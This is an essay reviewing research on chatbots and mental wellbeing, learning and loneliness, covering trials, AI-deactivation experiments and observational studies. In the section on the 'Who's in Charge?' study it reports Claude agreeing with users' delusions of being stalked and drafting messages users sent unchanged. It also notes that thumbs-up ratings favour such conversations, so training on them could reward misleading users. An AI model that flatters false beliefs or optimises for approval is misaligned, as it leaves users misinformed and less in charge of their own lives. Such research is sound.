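Whether an effect counts as boosting or buffering depends partly on the circumstances. An app that keeps students' wellbeing steady during exams might raise it in a quiet month. Buffering is also close to resilience as an outcome, but researchers would need to record what each student went through during the term to show that.

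### What a waitlist can rule out

People on a waitlist receive the app after the trial. Comparing them with the treated group separates the app's effect from changes that would have happened anyway, because both groups go through the same exams and holidays, and people who signed up at a low point have the same chance in either group to recover on their own.

Wellbeing can improve considerably without a chatbot. *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being* (Tong, Wong and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which adults in Hong Kong had ten short scripted chatbot conversations, one a day, on subjects such as anger, stress and personal values. By the last survey, overall wellbeing on a scale from 0 to 10 had risen by 0.70 points among users and 0.53 points among people on the waitlist, and the two groups did not differ significantly. A company that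 surveyed only its users could have reported a medium-sized improvement (d = 0.51).

After ten days, the chatbot group knew more about mental health and had stronger intentions to use digital wellbeing tools than the waitlist group. Both differences had disappeared by the last survey, which was scheduled for day 21 although the paper calls it a one-month follow-up. The chatbots did not significantly raise people's confidence that they could look after themselves at either point. By the end, 27% of the chatbot group had dropped out, compared with 9% of the waitlist group. Those who dropped out had been more depressed and anxious at the start, so the uneven dropout may have made the chatbots look more effective than they were.

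A waitlist does not remove demand effects, in which participants guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. The Flourish researchers told students in the app group that they would be using a "science-based well-being app". After six weeks of exercises meant to build resilience, a student might agree more strongly that they recover quickly from hard times because that now seems the right answer. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. They note that 58% of users mentioned better wellbeing when asked what the app was like, but demand effects could have shaped those answers too.

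Students who wanted to please the researchers would probably also have reported less stress and anxiety. The students in the trial did not, which is some evidence against a pure demand effect. The results could still reflect a narrower demand effect, limited to the qualities that the app encourages.

Novelty could also explain short-term gains. *Artificial Intelligence as a Personal Coach* (Potel and Kumashiro, 2026) describes a language-learning study in which students were keen on a chatbot at first but soon lost interest, compared with students who had a human partner. Flourish does not fit this pattern well. The share of students using it fell from 96% in the first two weeks to 76% in the last two, but the difference in pleasant moods between the groups grew from d = 0.23 in week 4 to 0.33 in week 6. Resilience might have changed differently, but the researchers measured it only at the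 beginning and the end.

### Comparisons with another chatbot or exercise

To test whether a chatbot's design matters, researchers need an active control, which is a control group that gets something comparable. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatMind, a chatbot built on solution-focused therapy, with ordinary ChatGPT and with a group that only completed questionnaires. ChatMind asks about a person's problem and guides them to a small step they could take. The ChatGPT group had to talk about whatever was bothering them, as if to a therapy chatbot. Both chatbot groups were meant to have nine sessions over three weeks.

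On a 27-point depression scale, scores fell by 2.7 points more with ChatMind than with questionnaires alone, and by 2.5 points more with ChatGPT. Both are below the roughly 3.3 points that researchers usually treat as a noticeable improvement for a patient. Neither chatbot significantly improved wellbeing, anxiety or scores on a second depression scale.

ChatMind did not significantly outperform ChatGPT on any measure. But the trial had only 147 participants, more than a third of whom did not complete the final survey. On the main depression scale, the confidence interval runs from an advantage of 0.46 standard deviations for ChatMind to one of 0.39 for ChatGPT, so either could be considerably better. ChatMind's advantage over questionnaires remained significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.046) only because Kuta and colleagues used a one-tailed test, which detects a difference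 in only one direction. A two-tailed test would roughly double the p-value.

A much larger experiment did find that a chatbot's design affects users' wellbeing, at least for a short time. *Human 2.0?* (Vannoy, Cadieux and Lyubomirsky, 2026) describes how researchers assigned 2,936 Americans to a neutral chatbot or to one of four that led structured conversations, for example about gratitude or meaning. All four improved mood, life satisfaction and the sense of meaning more than the neutral chatbot did. Everyone talked to an AI, so getting attention from a chatbot cannot explain the difference.

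Most of the benefit may come from the exercise rather than the chatbot. Vannoy and colleagues also review experiments in which people who did gratitude and self-affirmation exercises with a chatbot felt much the same afterwards as people who did them without one. Those experiments had no neutral condition, so it is possible that neither version helped. In another study, students who reflected on their work with an AI became more confident and did better in a later exam, but a replication found that a structured survey worked about as well. A chatbot could still be useful if it persuaded more people to do the exercise. Researchers could test this by offering some people a chatbot and others a worksheet, then including everyone in the results, even those who never started.

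### Whether the benefits last

Of the 24 randomized trials in *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence in Positive and Existential Psychiatry* (2026), 17 measured depression and only eight measured wellbeing or life satisfaction. The best evidence on how long benefits last therefore comes mostly from studies of therapy chatbots.

*Conversational Agent Interventions for Mental Health Problems* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2023) pooled 32 trials with 6,089 participants. Its search ended in May 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and covered virtual-reality programs and avatars as well as chatbots. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) pooled 29 trials in adults who already had symptoms of depression or anxiety. The table gives the effects as Hedges' g, a version of d adjusted for small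 samples. Positive numbers mean improvement.

| Meta-analysis | Outcome | End of treatment | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Depression | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| | Anxiety | 0.29 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| | Wellbeing or quality of life | 0.27 | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Gong, Yao and colleagues | Depression | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| | Anxiety | 0.26 | 0.19 (not significant) |

Later papers sometimes simplify these results. For example, *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites He and colleagues' meta-analysis as finding no significant long-term effects on depression or anxiety. The meta-analysis did find a small effect on depression at 9 to 16 weeks (0.26), but it was practically zero from 17 weeks onwards (0.01).

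A follow-up result may also be non-significant only because there were too few trials. Gong, Yao and colleagues divided the depression follow-ups into those shorter and longer than three months and found no significant effect in either group, although the estimates (0.36 and 0.28) were close to the significant overall estimate of 0.32. Tong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 18 trials whose benefits had disappeared after three months, but only two of those trials had a three-month follow-up, according to *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* (2026).

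He and colleagues' result for wellbeing is more discouraging. The confidence interval at follow-up runs from −0.19 to 0.11, which is consistent with at most a small lasting benefit. The short-term benefit was 0.44 against a waitlist or questionnaires alone, but only 0.13, and not significant, against an active control. Weak controls do not always inflate results. For depression, Gong, Yao and colleagues found a slightly larger effect against active controls (0.60) than against passive ones (0.49), though they rated the certainty of their evidence as low or very low.

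Newer technology has not clearly solved the problem. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (2026) found an improvement of 0.40 in depression at the end of treatment, but almost none in anxiety (0.03).

Waitlists make long follow-ups difficult because the people on them eventually get the treatment. Tong and colleagues and Kuta and colleagues both gave their control groups access when the trial ended, so nobody was left untreated for a later comparison. The gap between the groups can also shrink for two reasons. Users may slip back, as they did in Hong Kong, where their intention to use digital wellbeing tools fell from 4.0 to 3.3 on a seven-point scale between the last two surveys, while the waitlist group's hardly changed. Or the control group may catch up, and then the chatbot may have helped people recover sooner without making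 them any stronger in the end. An active control is better for long trials because researchers can follow both groups for as long as participants are willing.

### Coaching people to act

Coaching chatbots aim to change what people do, so their trials could provide better evidence of growth than questionnaires about mood. Potel and Kumashiro conclude in their review of coaching for education and health that such chatbots can support motivation and some behaviour changes in the short term, but that lasting results are inconsistent. They consider much of the evidence preliminary, and several of the studies had no control group.

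*GROW* (Shah, Lalwani and Salam, 2026) describes one such chatbot for students. It asks what a student values, helps them turn this into a specific goal with small steps, and schedules check-ins in their calendar, halfway through and at the end. At each check-in, the student reports what they have done and can keep, change or pause the goal. The design is promising for someone like Ruth, who could set a date for the conversation with her manager and would then have to report whether she had it.

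Shah and colleagues had thirty undergraduates use GROW for a week, without a control group, to learn how students experienced the system and where it frustrated them. The design suited that purpose but could not show that GROW helped anyone achieve more. Students who volunteer for a goal-setting study may be about to act anyway, a week is too short for novelty to wear off, and the chatbot estimates progress from students' own reports. GROW also displays a score for how regularly students check in, which would fall if a student checked in less because they no longer needed the chatbot.

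Quan and colleagues recorded 1,093 sessions with PAIR, a chatbot that helps people manage their emotions, but these came from 19 people over 14 days, with no control group. Users felt more positive after guided conversations. However, people often open such an app when something has upset them, and they would usually feel somewhat better a little later without it. Recording more sessions does not solve this problem. Users also rated the conversations as more helpful as the study went on, which is encouraging because it suggests the benefit was not just novelty, but these ratings still measure satisfaction with the sessions.

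Vannoy and colleagues describe several studies with better comparisons. In one, people who rehearsed social situations with a chatbot and got feedback from it became more confident in communicating, compared with a condition without feedback. In another, people who completed a four-week social skills programme with an AI felt more capable socially than an untrained group, and independent clinicians judged that their speech had become clearer.

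In the most useful experiment on comfort-zone expansion, college students talked to an AI about either good social interactions or a breathing exercise. Those who discussed social interactions reported more contact with people the next day. Two days later, they also responded faster in a conversation with a stranger. Response speed is harder to adjust to please a researcher than a questionnaire answer is, and because both groups talked to an AI, that alone can't explain the difference. A follow-up after three months could have shown whether these students were still seeing more people.

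## What people can do when the AI is taken away

If a chatbot has made someone more capable, they should still be more capable when they can't use it. Teachers give beginners a lot of help, called scaffolding, and withdraw it as the beginners improve. *The Unspoken Crisis of Learning* (dos Santos and Birdwell, 2025) describes a learner's comfort zone as the tasks they can do alone, which expands when they practise slightly harder tasks with help that fades. A chatbot's help doesn't fade unless someone designs it to, so a student can finish harder and harder assignments without becoming able to do more alone. The paper offers no data, but researchers can test the idea by taking the AI away.

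Researchers can take the AI away in two ways. In a deactivation experiment, people temporarily stop using AI in daily life, and researchers see how their lives change. In an unaided test, people practise a task with AI and then do a similar task alone. If Ruth gave up her chatbot for two weeks, she might phone her sister in the evenings instead. Researchers would learn something about her social life, but not whether she can say no to her manager.

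### Two weeks without AI

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. They adapted this design from studies in which people gave up social media. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

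Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. The 14-day group also saw people in person more often (0.18) and felt more supported (0.10). The difference between the groups in how many people they interacted with each day grew over the two weeks. Mood, overall wellbeing and time spent working did not change significantly.

The effect on loneliness is small. A random member of the 14-day group would be less lonely than a random member of the other group about 53% of the time. But 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, so even a small social effect from giving it up is notable. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI replaces small requests that used to bring people together. Some participants asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. However, only 7.7% of the 14-day group's written comments mentioned turning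 to people instead of AI, and 42% described little or no social change.

An experiment that added AI to people's lives supports the same conclusion. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026), an article in Fortune, describes a French trial with 12,365 adults. Half had personal conversations with a chatbot for 28 days, and the rest carried on as usual. The chatbot users enjoyed the conversations, but compared with the other group they became lonelier and less satisfied with life, ate more meals alone, and spent less time with friends and family. These changes could be real but very small, since a trial this large can detect slight differences.

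Everyone in the deactivation experiment had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week. People who need AI for their jobs, or who can't face an evening without it, would probably have refused, so the results may not apply to them. The 14-day group could earn $80 for complying and the one-day group $5.71, which may be why 26% of the one-day group missed the final survey, compared with 14% of the 14-day group. Adjusting for this dropout gave similar results. Participants also knew how long they had to abstain and reported their own loneliness and social contact, so, as in the Flourish trial, they may have given the answers they thought the researchers expected.

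### Effects that appeared two weeks later

Two weeks after the experiment ended, 442 participants answered another survey. The 14-day group was still less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.16 standard deviations. It also felt more competent and more autonomous, by 0.18 standard deviations each, although neither difference had been significant when the abstention ended. Competence and autonomy are the measured outcomes closest to personal growth, and the researchers would have missed these differences if they had stopped collecting data on day 14.

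Zhao and colleagues suggest that some effects take longer than two weeks to develop. Perhaps people felt more capable when they looked back on having managed without AI. The effects may also have been present on day 14 but slightly too small to reach statistical significance. Dropout could also have contributed, since 76% of the 14-day group answered the later survey, compared with 66% of the one-day group.

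People can also feel more competent without becoming more competent. *Fluency Without Evidence* (Zahra, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a small study of two graduate courses, found that students rated their own AI literacy higher after a semester with a chatbot designed to question them, but those who answered knowledge questions scored no better than before. Similarly, at the deactivation experiment's follow-up, the 14-day group reported less AI use than the one-day group, but account records from participants who shared them showed no significant difference.

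Given the late results, a coaching chatbot trial that finds no effect after two or three weeks is weak evidence that there will never be one. If an unexpected effect appears only in a later survey, a second trial should test for it specifically.

### Practising with AI and working without it

The best-known test of unaided performance took place in a Turkish high school in 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports on nearly a thousand students over four maths sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam on similar problems without help. During practice, some classes had only books and notes, some had a chatbot much like ChatGPT, and some had a tutor version. The tutor had the solutions and common mistakes in its hidden instructions, along with a rule to give hints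 without revealing the answer.

Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than students with books, but 17% lower on the exam. Students with the tutor scored 127% higher in practice than those with books, and about the same on the exam. The tutor's safeguards prevented the loss on the exam, but a developer who evaluated the tutor by practice scores would have greatly overestimated how much it taught.

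The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports that the ordinary chatbot gave the right answer only 51% of the time when asked for it outright. However, its mistakes lowered practice scores much more than exam scores. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students did worse on the exam mainly because they had asked for answers instead of working through the problems.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found similar losses among adults after sessions of 10 to 15 minutes, and also measured whether people gave up. In the best-controlled of their three trials, participants solved fraction problems with or without GPT-5. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The GPT-5 group solved 71% of these, compared with 77% for the other group. The GPT-5 group also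 skipped more problems (10% against 7%), but chance could explain that difference.

The effect on skipping was clearer in a trial with reading questions, where people who had been given AI earlier skipped 8% of the questions and the others skipped 1%. It was also significant in the first fraction trial (20% versus 11%), but that trial excluded people who solved too few practice problems, and AI could have helped weaker participants pass this check.

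Persistence is the outcome closest to emotional resilience in these experiments. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels like more effort. They also think people who never work alone don't discover what they can do, which would fit the late rise in felt competence among people who gave up AI. A simpler explanation is that participants were annoyed to lose a useful tool and had little reason to try, since their pay did not depend on their answers. Nobody tested them again, so the effect may have lasted only a few minutes.

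*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) examines ten years of records from ALEKS, an online maths platform, for signs of a lasting effect. It compares word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with interactive graph problems, which are much harder to paste. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, college students' learning time on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. On supervised tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If students would otherwise have got 60% of word problems right, they would now get about 53% right.

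On unsupervised tests, the same odds rose by 85%, which is hard to explain unless students were using AI. But the records do not show which students used it, and the confidence interval for the supervised result is wide, from a 44% to a 2% fall in the odds.

### When AI helps people learn

In some experiments, using AI left people more capable without it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students allowed to use AI did better on a test without it immediately afterwards. They also did somewhat better a week later, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Cheating may explain some of the immediate gain, because more students in the AI group broke the rules during the first test.

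| Experiment | Unaided score after practice with AI | Unaided score after practice without AI | Difference (d) | When tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary chatbot | 27% | 32% | −0.19 | Same session |
| Bastani and colleagues, tutor | 32% | 32% | −0.01 | Same session |
| Liu and colleagues, first fraction trial | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | Immediately |
| Liu and colleagues, second fraction trial | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | Immediately |
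| Liu and colleagues, reading trial | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | Immediately |
| Contractor and Reyes, first test | 64% | 56% | +0.28 | Same session |
| Contractor and Reyes, second test | 54% | 50% | +0.21 | One week later |

Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other studies and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, so it would be wrong to say that AI generally makes people learn less. But many experiments in this field test specially designed tutors, so the average may not apply to the chatbots most people use.

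The results probably differ partly because people used the AI differently. The undergraduates most often asked it for explanations. In the second fraction trial, 61% of people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They later solved 65% of the problems without it, while people who had asked for hints solved 76%. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports that people who got a lot of help from AI did well on a later unaided task if they had stayed engaged, but not if they had engaged little. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) also reports that people who kept thinking for themselves while using AI did better afterwards.

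These comparisons may reflect differences between the people more than differences in how they used AI. In the fraction trial, participants who had access to AI but said they didn't use it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% for those who never had access. Both groups had practised alone, so those who didn't use AI were probably better at fractions or more motivated to begin with. The same could be true of people who ask for hints.

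Experiments that steer people towards one way of using AI avoid this problem. Contractor and Reyes found six that did so with learners, for example by withholding answers or requiring notes. Four of the six improved later test scores, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) instead randomly varied how many points people lost each time they asked for help with a logic puzzle. Each request revealed where one object belonged. People who could get help for a small deduction later improved less than those offered no help, but with only 124 participants the difference was not significant by the usual standard.

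Asking users would not have revealed these losses. In the Turkish school, students with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, and students with the tutor believed they had done better on the exam when they hadn't. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) found that people using a standard chatbot felt they understood a lot but learned the least of four groups, while those given guided hints learned the most. These experiments are the clearest measured evidence that help that makes a task easier now can leave people less capable later.

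### Why this may not apply to emotional coping

Students practise maths by working out the answers, so a chatbot that supplies the answers takes that practice away. Comfort doesn't necessarily have this effect. Tomas, the user whose wife has just died, still has to live through his grief even if he talks about her with a chatbot every evening. People often turn to friends for comfort after a death, and this need not make them less able to cope with the next death.

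Repeated reassurance is more like the maths case, because each answer settles a worry that the person might otherwise have learned to tolerate. But none of these experiments measured how people handled a worry or a setback, and skipping a fraction problem when nothing depends on it is very different from avoiding a friend or a manager.

An unaided test of coping is also harder to run than a test of fractions, because people don't all face the same bereavement at the same time. Fears are easier to test, because people often have to face them without a chatbot anyway, as Ruth will when she is alone with her manager.

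A trial could give people either a soothing or a coaching chatbot for a month, block AI for everyone for the next month, and count how many situations from a list like Ruth's each person entered each month. If the coached group did better only while it had the coach, the chatbot prompted people to act but didn't make them more able to act alone.

### When relying on AI is reasonable

Some uses of AI may be like glasses, which don't improve eyesight and which we don't judge by how well people see without them. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users of language models in South Korea to go without them for four working days. Participants put off tasks, accepted lower standards in their writing, and found it awkward to ask others for help. One compared the experience to living without a dishwasher, and another to writing documents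 without Microsoft Word.

Oh and colleagues interpret these difficulties as signs that people had reorganized their work around a tool, and caution against treating them as lost skill. That seems right, because people do worse when they suddenly lose almost any tool they are used to, even one that never harmed them. To tell whether a tool has weakened people, researchers need to compare them with similar people who did not have it, as the maths experiments did. However, all ten participants believed that language models had held back their skills, and one called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug".

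Whether unaided performance matters depends on what the person needs the skill for. Liu and colleagues argue that pupils should master fractions, even though a calculator can do them, because algebra builds on them. This is a good reason to test a 12-year-old without AI, but a weaker one for testing a 50-year-old who no longer needs algebra. Their own trials tested people recruited online, not schoolchildren.

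People may also need a skill so they can check the tool or take over when it fails. Bastani and colleagues give the example of autopilot, which the US aviation regulator advised pilots to use less so that they would keep the skills to fly safely without it. Better technology does not entirely remove this concern, because a pilot who rarely has to take over gets little practice at it. The concern is much smaller for a shopper who uses AI to choose a toaster.

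A person's own goals matter too. One of the ten participants, a graduate student, said she did not need to learn to write code without AI because she was a researcher and not a developer. Her reliance seems fine by Anthropic's standard, which is whether people would endorse it on reflection. Another student said she had never done a coding task without ChatGPT, doubted that she could, and had little desire to learn. Her case is harder to judge because relying on ChatGPT may have taken away her interest in learning.

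For some people, unaided performance is the wrong test. If a man with dyslexia uses AI to write to his landlord, the important question is whether he gets his heating repaired. A woman with severe anxiety who plans every train journey with a chatbot may now visit her brother each month for the first time in years. Her comfort zone has expanded, even if she would stay at home without the chatbot. Testing her without it would still be useful, because it would show how much she would lose if her phone died on the way or the company withdrew the service.

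## Studies of people already using assistants and companions

Few trials of general-purpose chatbots have lasted more than a month, and many participants talked to the chatbot because researchers paid them to. Observational studies, which record what people do without assigning them to anything, can follow users for a year and include people who turn to a chatbot because they are lonely or in trouble. They can also find rare events. If one conversation in 1,300 goes badly wrong, the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, in which 2,302 people had one conversation each, would have contained about two such conversations. But users differ in many ways besides how they use AI, so causes are harder to identify than in a trial.

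### Conversations that could disempower users

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. The paper defines a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. Losing a skill doesn't count in itself, so someone who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered.

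A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly rated the potential for disempowerment as none, mild, moderate or severe.

| Type of potential | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI supports a doubtful belief or fails to correct a misperception | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information |
| Value judgement distortion | The user regularly asks the AI what is right, for example whether they are a good person | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI |
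| Action distortion | The user hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life |

A small Claude model first discarded conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest. The larger model also wrote summaries, which the researchers grouped by theme to study patterns without reading people's messages. More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test, because a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level in all but the severe cases. The small model also discarded just over a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

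Reality distortion was the most common of the three severe types, with potential for it found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two were each found in more than one conversation in 10,000. At these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

Moderate cases were much more common when people asked about their own lives. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some type, compared with under 1% of those about software development. In some of the worst conversations, users presented technical glitches and coincidences as proof that they were being stalked, and Claude agreed. In others, users asked Claude what to write to a romantic interest, sent its messages almost unchanged, and came back for more.

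Ruth's wasted month would hardly affect these figures, because each evening of reassurance and redrafting would probably count as mild. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so her 30 evenings would look the same as single evenings from 30 different people.

### Higher ratings for riskier conversations

Sharma and colleagues also classified more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average, for all three types. The pattern held across topics, so it is not only due to users rating conversations about relationships more generously than those about code.

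The researchers then looked at cases where the transcript suggested the harm had already happened. Ratings were still above average when users had adopted a false belief, but well below average when users had acted against their own values. The latter ratings were low partly because the researchers identified many of these cases by expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me".

Ratings can therefore detect only harm that a user notices before leaving the conversation, which excludes a false belief the user still holds or a message the user will regret next week. A developer who trained a model on these ratings could reward conversations that mislead people, as long as the people stayed misled. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. On 360 invented prompts designed to elicit replies that disempower the user,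 it did not reliably favour the safer reply.

Users rated whole conversations, so their ratings do not prove that they liked the risky replies themselves. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

Among the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common over the year and rose sharply around June 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at about that time, but the increase continued over several months, so the new models probably don't explain all of it. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

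An invented example shows how the second explanation could work. Suppose 1,000 people leave a rating one month, 50 of them after a risky conversation and 400 after Claude made an obvious mistake. If a better model halves the number of obvious mistakes and nothing else changes, only 800 people leave a rating. The share of risky conversations rises from 5% to 6.25%, although their number stays the same.

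### Why a transcript does not show harm

Suppose two men each ask Claude to write an apology to their wife, and both send it unchanged. One wife is touched, and the couple talk for the first time in a week. The other can tell that her husband didn't write it, and is more hurt than before. The transcripts could be identical, and a classifier would then rate them the same. Sharma and colleagues compare the potential for disempowerment to a doctor's power over a patient, which can harm or help depending on how the doctor uses it.

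The researchers also searched for signs of actual harm. Users appeared to have adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their values in 0.018%. These figures are probably too low, because most people who regret sending a message don't go back to the same conversation to say so. Researchers have to ask users directly to find out how they fared. The classifier also made errors that could inflate some counts. For example, it flagged conversations in which users had told the AI to call them master as cases of users treating the AI as their master.

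### Whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters (*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026). Overall, people who used the app more intensively had higher wellbeing. But the 12% who used it mainly for companionship had lower wellbeing than other users, especially if they used it intensively or confided in it a lot. The first result may partly reflect how the researchers measured intensity. They asked whether people were proud to tell others about their chatbots, and cheerful people may be more likely to say yes.

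The survey measured everything at one time, so it can't show whether companionship with a chatbot makes people unhappy or unhappy people seek it out. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, called reverse causation, and found that people with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use the app for companionship. The university's announcement, Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), emphasizes the first possibility, but the survey supports both equally well.

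Surveying the same people several times helps to show whether social chatbot use comes before loneliness or follows it. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times in 12 months. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 26% to 30% of participants in each survey said they used chatbots socially, for instance for company or advice on life decisions.

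Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and that people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated over the same interval. On a broader measure of social connection, less connected people later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict lower connection.

The usual method for such data is a cross-lagged analysis, which predicts each variable from the earlier values of both. For surveys in January and May, a simple version is:

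isolation in May = a × isolation in January + b × chatbot use in January

chatbot use in May = c × chatbot use in January + d × isolation in January

If b is positive, then among people who reported the same isolation in January, those who used chatbots more were more isolated in May. This is better evidence than a single survey because it accounts for lonely people using chatbots more to begin with, but it does not establish that chatbots caused the change.

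Some other change in a person's life could increase chatbot use first and isolation later. For example, a woman who starts working from home in January may soon begin chatting to an AI at lunch, but only lose touch with her colleagues by May. Folk and Dunn accounted for several major life events, including moving home, breaking up and becoming a parent, but a survey can't cover every such change.

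Imprecise measurement can also produce a false effect. Suppose Ana's isolation is always 5 out of 7 and she uses a chatbot every day, while Ben's is always 3 and he never uses one. In January, Ana answers on a good day and Ben on a bad one, and both answer 4. In May, they answer 5 and 3. The analysis treats them as having started at the same level, so Ana's chatbot seems to have made her more isolated, although neither has changed. Folk and Dunn measured isolation with a single question, so this could explain some of the link they found.

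Elizabeth Dunn offers another explanation for why the two measures gave different results. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, she suggests that chatbot use affects how isolated people feel but not their more stable view of themselves. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory. Experiments with random assignment, such as the one by Zhao and colleagues in which people gave up AI for two weeks, provide firmer evidence of a small effect on loneliness.

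### Who is still answering a year later

Only 979 of Folk and Dunn's 2,149 participants completed all four surveys. Dropout was also high in a second study of Character.AI users. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 people at the start and 439 of them about a year later. Most of the others had stopped using the website where the researchers had recruited them. People who had used Character.AI more intensively, and people who had been happier, were less likely to take the follow-up survey.

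This selective dropout makes simple averages misleading. On a seven-point scale, average life satisfaction was 4.99 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second. The first average includes everyone, but the second includes only those who returned, who had been less satisfied to begin with. Some of the fall would have appeared even if nobody's satisfaction had changed.

The researchers therefore compared the same people over time and used a Heckman correction, which estimates how likely each person was to return and adjusts the results. The correction works best if it includes something that affects whether people return but is otherwise unrelated to their wellbeing. The researchers used the number of tasks each person had previously completed on the recruitment website. That number may also be related to wellbeing, since people who complete thousands of online tasks may be short of work or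 stuck at home. The correction also can't account for unmeasured changes after the first survey. For example, people may have stopped answering because they fell in love or because they were too depressed to open the email.

Intensive use at the start did not directly predict lower wellbeing a year later. However, people who used the app intensively at the start tended to still do so at the follow-up, when intensive users had lower wellbeing and spent less time with people in person. The paper interprets this to mean that sustained use takes time away from other people, which makes users less happy. The estimated effect is tiny, with a one-standard-deviation rise in use lowering wellbeing by about 0.02 standard deviations through reduced in-person contact.

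Low wellbeing could also have led to heavier app use and less time with people, because the second survey measured all three at once. Someone who became depressed in the tenth month might have withdrawn from friends and used the app more. The researchers replaced use at the second survey with simulated levels from earlier in the year. The link with lower wellbeing remained but weakened as the simulated levels moved closer to use at the start, which would also be expected if unhappiness had led to heavier use.

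Selection can distort a single survey too. In the first Character.AI study, 237 people shared their chat logs. According to the supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, people with lower wellbeing and those who confided more in chatbots were more likely to share. The correction for this used age, gender, relationship status and time on the app, but not wellbeing or confiding.

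### Early signs of problematic use

*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) describes a five-week study run in 2024. The researchers asked 89 people to talk to a chatbot about emotional and social matters for at least ten minutes a day, while 60 others used technology as usual. By the end, the first group had become more attached to the AI, but neither group reported becoming more dependent.

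A year later, Suh, Hadley and Saha surveyed 114 of the same people for *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026). They found no reliable difference between the groups, though the sample may have been too small to detect one. They then looked for earlier signs of problematic use, meaning use that is hard to control and interferes with the rest of a person's life. People who had shown any sign in 2024 of using AI to escape their problems scored about half a point higher for problematic use, on a five-point scale, than people who had shown none. The difference was similar for people who had used AI to feel less lonely.

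What people used AI for seemed to matter more than how often they used it. Using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties statistically accounted for 77% of the link between social motives and problematic use, while frequency of use accounted for 22%. If this is right, a company that counts messages to detect problematic use will miss much of it.

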